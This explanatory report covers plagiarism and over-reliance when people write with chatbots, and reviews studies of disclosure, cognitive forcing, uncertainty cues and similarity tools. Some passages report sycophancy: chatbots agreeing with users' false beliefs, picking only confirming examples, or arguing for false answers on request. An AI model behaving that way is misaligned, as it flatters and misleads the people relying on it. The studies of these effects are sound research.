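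Mossel expects that much of the recent scientific literature contains automated plagiarism. His evidence is that many researchers write with AI, but this doesn't show how many of them also take ideas from it or how many of those ideas are borrowed. He also says that while the training data stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or retrieved it. That makes it difficult to show that a particular result is original, and equally difficult to show that it is copied unless someone finds the source.

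Missing citations can be a problem even when a result is new, because a new proof can build on earlier methods that deserve credit. Miller (2026) complained in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that OpenAI had cited earlier work poorly in a report on ten advances in mathematics and computer science. That complaint could be fair even if nobody had proved the theorems before.

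Earp and colleagues describe Smith's case as a "responsibility gap", in which someone is harmed but nobody is clearly to blame. They compare it to getting advice from a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago and has forgotten where the idea came from. The colleague could take some of the blame, but a chatbot can't. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because companies decide what to train their models on and whether to build tools that trace sources.

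Companies currently leave most of the risk with users. Wührl and colleagues report that in May 2026, Microsoft's terms for Copilot still described it as for entertainment only and rejected responsibility for any copyright infringement by users. Microsoft does offer to cover its business customers' legal fees. In a German case over song lyrics, OpenAI argued that users were responsible for infringement caused by their prompts, but the court disagreed. The ruling was about copyright, so it wouldn't necessarily help a researcher accused of plagiarism.

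### Honesty about where the work came from

Others would ask whether the writer was honest about the origins of the work, instead of who stole what. Lemley and Ouellette (2025) argue in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* that rules against plagiarism protect this honesty. They treat failing to verify claims or read the relevant literature as a separate problem, poor scholarship. On this view, researchers who say that a chatbot wrote their paragraph have been honest, and missing Smith's article is poor scholarship rather than plagiarism.

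The Max Planck essay proposes extending the ACM's definition to cover work taken from "another human or machine". Researchers would then treat a chatbot much like a colleague, thanking it for a helpful discussion, putting its wording in quotation marks and citing its ideas as dated personal communications. But the essay finds no satisfactory way to let a machine write a whole paper, because a ghostwriter would have to be named as one or listed as an author, and a machine can't take on an author's responsibilities.

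A technology company takes a similar position in a statement that appears in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. The company says that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. Its staff take responsibility for the proofs being correct but credit the mathematical arguments to the system.

*Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* already require authors to disclose their use of AI and don't allow AI to be listed as an author, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices* (2026). Resnik and Hosseini report that the NIH has warned it may refer a case for a misconduct investigation if it detects improper use of AI after awarding a grant.

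Disclosure stops the researchers in Smith's case from taking credit for a paragraph they didn't write, but it doesn't give Smith any credit. Citing the chatbot could even make things worse if readers assume the idea began there. Lemley and Ouellette add that a simple disclosure rule treats someone who used AI to correct their spelling the same as someone who had it write their thesis.

More detailed disclosure also has drawbacks. Earp and colleagues consider publishing every prompt and answer, but this could expose private information, discourage people from experimenting and leave reviewers with hundreds of messages to read. A shorter statement depends on authors remembering which ideas came from the chatbot, and they often misremember this.

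Some advice goes beyond disclosure. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* (2026) urges researchers never to paste AI text into work for the public and to write everything themselves, using the AI's version only as an example. This would prevent most verbatim copying. It would not help Smith, though, because the researchers could still rewrite her argument in their own words, making the borrowing even harder to detect.

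How much honesty about sources readers expect also depends on the setting. Martin points out that a biologist needn't cite Darwin for the theory of evolution, and that people brainstorming with a chatbot usually care more about the options than about who thought of them. He suggests distinguishing areas where credit matters, such as scientific publishing, from those where it doesn't. However, a suggestion from a casual brainstorm may end up in a journal article a year later, when nobody can say where it came from.

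### Copyright infringement and undisclosed AI use

Plagiarism, copyright infringement and hiding the use of AI can each occur without the others, though people often confuse plagiarism with the other two. In the examples below, the journal requires authors to disclose any use of AI, and no exception to copyright applies.

| Example | Plagiarism | Copyright infringement | Undisclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
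| A historian says that a chatbot helped with an article, but presents a passage it supplied from an 1850 book as new | Yes | No, the copyright has expired | No |
| A blogger publishes the full lyrics of a recent song without permission, names the songwriter and says that a chatbot supplied them | No | Yes | No |
| A researcher has a chatbot sort interview answers into themes, checks the result and doesn't tell the journal | No | No | Yes |

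Copyright would be little help to Smith. Martin explains that it generally protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so a chatbot that rewords Smith's argument thoroughly enough doesn't infringe copyright. Smith may not own the copyright anyway, since academic authors often have to sign it over to their publisher. Lemley and Ouellette oppose extending copyright to cover such cases. They argue that the law lets people build freely on each other's ideas for good reasons, and that universities and journals should deal with plagiarism through their own rules and penalties.

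## What reduces false beliefs and accidental copying

Penalties for plagiarism apply after someone has copied a source. Other remedies work earlier, when a person words a question, reads the answer, checks it or writes it up. Several of these have helped in experiments, but most take extra time or lead people to reject good information along with bad.

### Asking for both sides

The easiest remedy is to ask an open question, such as "What does the evidence show about caffeine?" instead of "What are the risks of caffeine?" In Leung and Urminsky's test, however, a balanced query only slightly weakened the link between people's beliefs before and after the search. Leung and Urminsky also tested chatbots that cover several perspectives by default. These also reach users who don't realise that their question is one-sided.

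A user can also ask for the strongest case against their own view. Models generally follow such instructions, sometimes even when that means defending a false answer, as Adas and colleagues found. A good objection from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the user is wrong. Asking for the studies behind the objection is safer, because the user can look them up.

Thinking before asking a language model may also help. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment on myside bias, the tendency to favour arguments for one's own side, which is close to confirmation bias. Among people with enough time, those who worked alone first and then used a model showed less of this bias than those who never used one. The two groups gave about the same number of arguments, so the difference was not just due to writing less. Both groups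 began alone, so the benefit came from using the model afterwards. The evidence for beginning alone is weaker. With enough time, people who began alone tended to write better essays than those who had the model from the start, but under time pressure they tended to write worse ones.

### Training chatbots to agree less

Developers can reduce sycophancy by changing the scores they use in training. In the earlier example with β = 1, a one-point advantage in score raised the share of answers that agreed with a false belief from 30% to 54%. If the developer subtracts a penalty k from the score of every agreeing answer, then

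new odds of agreement = old odds × e^(1 − k)

A penalty of 1 cancels the raters' preference and keeps the share at 30%, while a penalty of 2 lowers it to 14%.

It is hard to penalise agreement only when the user is wrong, but a penalty on all agreement would push the chatbot to contradict users even when they are right. The slight increase in discouraging replies that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 5 may be a mild case of this. Penalising agreement would also not stop a chatbot from picking true examples that fit the user's guess, as GPT-5.1 did in the number-triple experiment.

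### Uncertainty in words and numbers

Chatbots can also flag answers that are likely to be wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers that contained phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing. Vague wording can also mislead users. In a study by Wu and colleagues, some participants mistook a tentative objection for support.

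A confidence percentage is harder to misread than a phrase like "fairly sure", and it helps the user decide whether to check an answer. Suppose a mistake would waste an hour, and a three-minute check catches 90% of errors. By the rule in the section on checking, the check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 3 / (60 × 0.9) = 5.6%. An answer marked 90% is therefore worth checking and one marked 97% isn't, but "fairly sure" could describe either. This only works if the percentages are accurate, meaning that about one in ten answers marked 90% is wrong.

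### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question without help, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

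One group received plain advice. Another also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with doubtful words highlighted in red or pink, based on the probability the model had assigned to each word. The last group got an argument that only implied an answer.

The table covers the logic questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The last two columns are calculated from the others and show how often people would choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's if 50% or 5% of the advice were bad.

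| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Right choices, half of advice bad | Right choices, 5% of advice bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 65% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 61% | 58% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people reject more bad advice. They also seemed to make people reject more good advice, though this second effect could be due to chance. If it is real, these methods may still help when the AI is wrong half the time, but they would do more harm than good with a reliable AI.

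On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice (p = 0.04). That result could be luck, because each person answered only two of these questions and the study made many comparisons. The reminder did not improve the balance on the jars. None of the three measures significantly changed how many questions people got right. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer.

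Highlighting is also limited because the model's probability for a word reflects how hard the word was to predict, not whether the claim is true. A model can split its probability between "big" and "large" and still assign a high probability to a wrong date.

### Warnings about AI in general

A general warning can make people doubt genuine news as well as fakes. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) asked 897 Canadians whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated fakes, had happened. Beforehand, some participants watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Others watched a video about AI art, and others watched no video.

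The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, or roughly four percentage points at these rates. The increase was about the same for genuine and fake news, and people became no better at telling them apart. Their average score on d′, a measure of this ability on which guessing scores zero, was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video.

Suppose 95% of the news someone reads is true, and a warning makes them reject four more items in every hundred, true and false alike. For each additional false story they reject, they also reject 19 additional true ones.

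The evidence for this side effect is modest. The analysis treated each person's eight ratings as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. A separate measure of people's general tendency to answer "fake" did not differ reliably between the groups. The video gave no advice on how to spot a fake, so a more specific warning might work better.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

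Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced the idea to research on AI advice. In its experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the cognitive forcing conditions, people had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait for it or ask for it.

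| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points, more than tripling it, although people with no AI still did much better. Over all questions, forcing made almost no difference. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the figures imply that when it was right, forcing lowered the share of correct ingredient choices from about 72% to 67%.

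By that estimate, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points if the AI were wrong only 5% of the time. The five-point loss is uncertain, because the researchers found no reliable overall difference between the two groups. But the estimate illustrates why forcing makes more sense for questions that chatbots often get wrong than for every question.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from these designs. They chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time, up from 2%. The rate for other people rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

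Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, everyone committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but those who got plain advice still followed 56% of the bad advice that differed from their own answer.

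*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions in AI-assisted writing. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. A control group got neither question.

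According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. They did better than the "what if" questions, but not reliably better than no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback with the assumption questions were less than half the odds with no questions. The study therefore gives little reason to think that either set helps. People who got both sets found them the most helpful, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to which designs work.

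Liu and colleagues suggest intervening only when someone's behaviour signals over-reliance. A tool might interrupt a user who pastes in whole paragraphs unedited but leave a careful reader alone. This could avoid much of the annoyance of interruptions, but their experiment identified the warning signs without testing an intervention.

### Making answers easier to check

*AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact supporting passage should also help, because it makes checking easier. Suppose again that a mistake would waste an hour and a check catches 90% of errors. If the user has to search a long report for ten minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 18.5%. If a link shortens the check to 30 seconds,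 the threshold falls to 0.9%.

Sources reduced over-reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but that does not show how much a link to the exact passage would add. A link also can't show what the answer left out. Blanchard and colleagues report that people in the same experiment relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Reading an explanation for contradictions is therefore an easy check, although it won't catch a consistent falsehood.

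### Getting help from an AI fact-checker

Another option is to have an AI do the checking. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) studied this at MIT. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged the item again. Afterwards, they judged new items alone.

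People were 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. But right after using it, their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items.

The chatbot may have made people worse at spotting fake news, but other results make this less certain. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. If people had lost a skill, they should have been worse at the start of a session too. They may instead have been tired after the conversations, or less alert because the chatbot had been doing the work. The later items may also have been harder, which can't be ruled out because no group did the same tasks without AI.

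A safer conclusion is that four weeks of correct answers and explanations did not teach people to spot fakes themselves. The chatbot was unusually reliable because the researchers had already removed the items it got wrong. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and they might have been just as willing to give up a right answer if the chatbot had been mistaken.

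The chatbot's style of conversation may matter. Rani and colleagues found that people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fake items afterwards, while those whose chatbot played devil's advocate did worse during the conversation. The devil's advocate result rests on six cases, and the styles were not assigned at random. It is still a reason for caution about asking a chatbot to argue the other side, since the chatbot may talk a user out of a correct answer.

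### Keeping writers involved

Some tools are designed to stop writers from accepting whole paragraphs of AI-generated text. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six versions that demanded more of the user. One version replied only with questions, another limited each reply to a sentence, and another made people draft their own answer before it replied.

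All six versions made people feel more strongly that the text was theirs. With the ordinary chatbot, people later recalled 38% of what they had written, compared with 88% when they had worked alone. The version that only asked questions raised this to about 78%, but drafting an answer first did not improve recall.

Writing a paragraph of 50 to 80 words took longer on average with each of the six versions than without AI. Participants also found the versions more frustrating than the ordinary chatbot, and some found ways around them. One met a minimum prompt length by adding strings of repeated letters.

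Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted false claims or remembered which ideas came from the AI. A stronger feeling of ownership over a borrowed idea could even be a drawback, because a writer who considers the idea their own has less reason to look for its source.

### Measuring and recording the AI's contribution

Welzel and Vincent tried to measure how much an AI suggestion shapes a text when the writer doesn't paste it in. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry, analyse a character's decision and rewrite the ending from another point of view. Each person had an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks. They compared every response with the suggestion for that task, including responses by people who had not seen it, to account for the similarities that any two texts about the same story will have.

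| Measure | What it compares | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | Words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structural similarity | Words together with their grammatical roles | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Semantic similarity | Overall meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Sentiment match | Positive, negative or neutral tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If two texts each contain 60 distinct words and share 12, their similarity is 12 / (60 + 60 − 12) = 0.11. For texts of that size, the rise from 0.093 to 0.108 means one or two more shared words. The increase in semantic similarity could be due to chance, and the clearest change was in tone.

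Most of the effect came from the analysis task, for which the AI gave a complete answer. For the rewriting task it gave only an outline, and people's texts resembled the AI's output less. Asking for an outline may therefore leave a writer more independent, but the difference could also be due to the tasks themselves.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers these similarities as they type. The writer pastes in any AI text they have consulted, and bars rise or fall with each edit. Four students who tried it said it made them more aware of their use of AI, although one concluded from the bars that they could rely on AI more.

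This feedback could make accidental plagiarism harder to detect. One student tried to make the bars go down. If the AI's paragraph contains someone else's argument, rewording the paragraph will lower the bars but leave the argument in place, and a text-matching program will be less likely to find the source.

A log is more useful for tracing ideas. HaLLMark, a research tool for writers, stores their exchanges with a language model and shows which parts of a document the model contributed. Writers then don't have to rely on memory, which was very unreliable in Zindulka and colleagues' test when the AI had supplied an idea and people had written it up themselves. But the log can't show whose work the chatbot drew on.

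A similarity checker covers part of that gap by finding long word-for-word matches with published text. It is worth running even if the writer asked the chatbot for original wording, because Aerni and colleagues found that such prompts lower the average overlap but don't rule out long copied passages. Someone still has to search the literature to find the sources of reworded ideas.

### A routine for an 800-word article

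The routine below arranges these remedies into steps for a journalist who wants to use a chatbot for an 800-word article on whether people should drink less coffee. The experiments tested the remedies separately, mostly on other tasks, so the effect of the whole routine is unknown.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Write down a provisional view and a rough outline before opening the chatbot | Experimental, but weak: people with enough time who began alone tended to write better essays, but committing to an answer did not stop people from following bad advice |
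| Ask what the evidence says about coffee and health, without mentioning the provisional view | Experimental, with a small effect |
| Ask for the best studies against the provisional view, then read them | Mostly common sense |
| Open the source for every figure, name and factual claim | Experimental support for providing sources; checking every claim is common sense |
| Find the exact words of every quotation in a recording, transcript or publication | Common sense |
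| Close the chatbot and write from notes | Experimental support for remembering the text better; common sense as a way to avoid copying |
| Save the chats and mark which ideas came from them | Common sense, based on experiments showing how often people forget |
| Run a similarity checker, then search for the main argument in different words | Tests show that checkers miss reworded ideas and that searches find only some of them |

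Checking the facts is likely to take the most time. If the article contains 12 factual claims from the chatbot and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the journalist checks all 12 and each check catches 90% of errors, the chance that an error remains falls to about 6%. At three minutes per claim, the checks take 36 minutes.

A journalist with less time could start by checking quotations, exact figures and claims that the article's conclusion depends on. Claims that fit the provisional view deserve as much attention as those that don't, because a journalist is least likely to question them. Saving the chats is worth doing even for a rushed article, because it takes almost no time and may be the only way to find out later where an idea came from.
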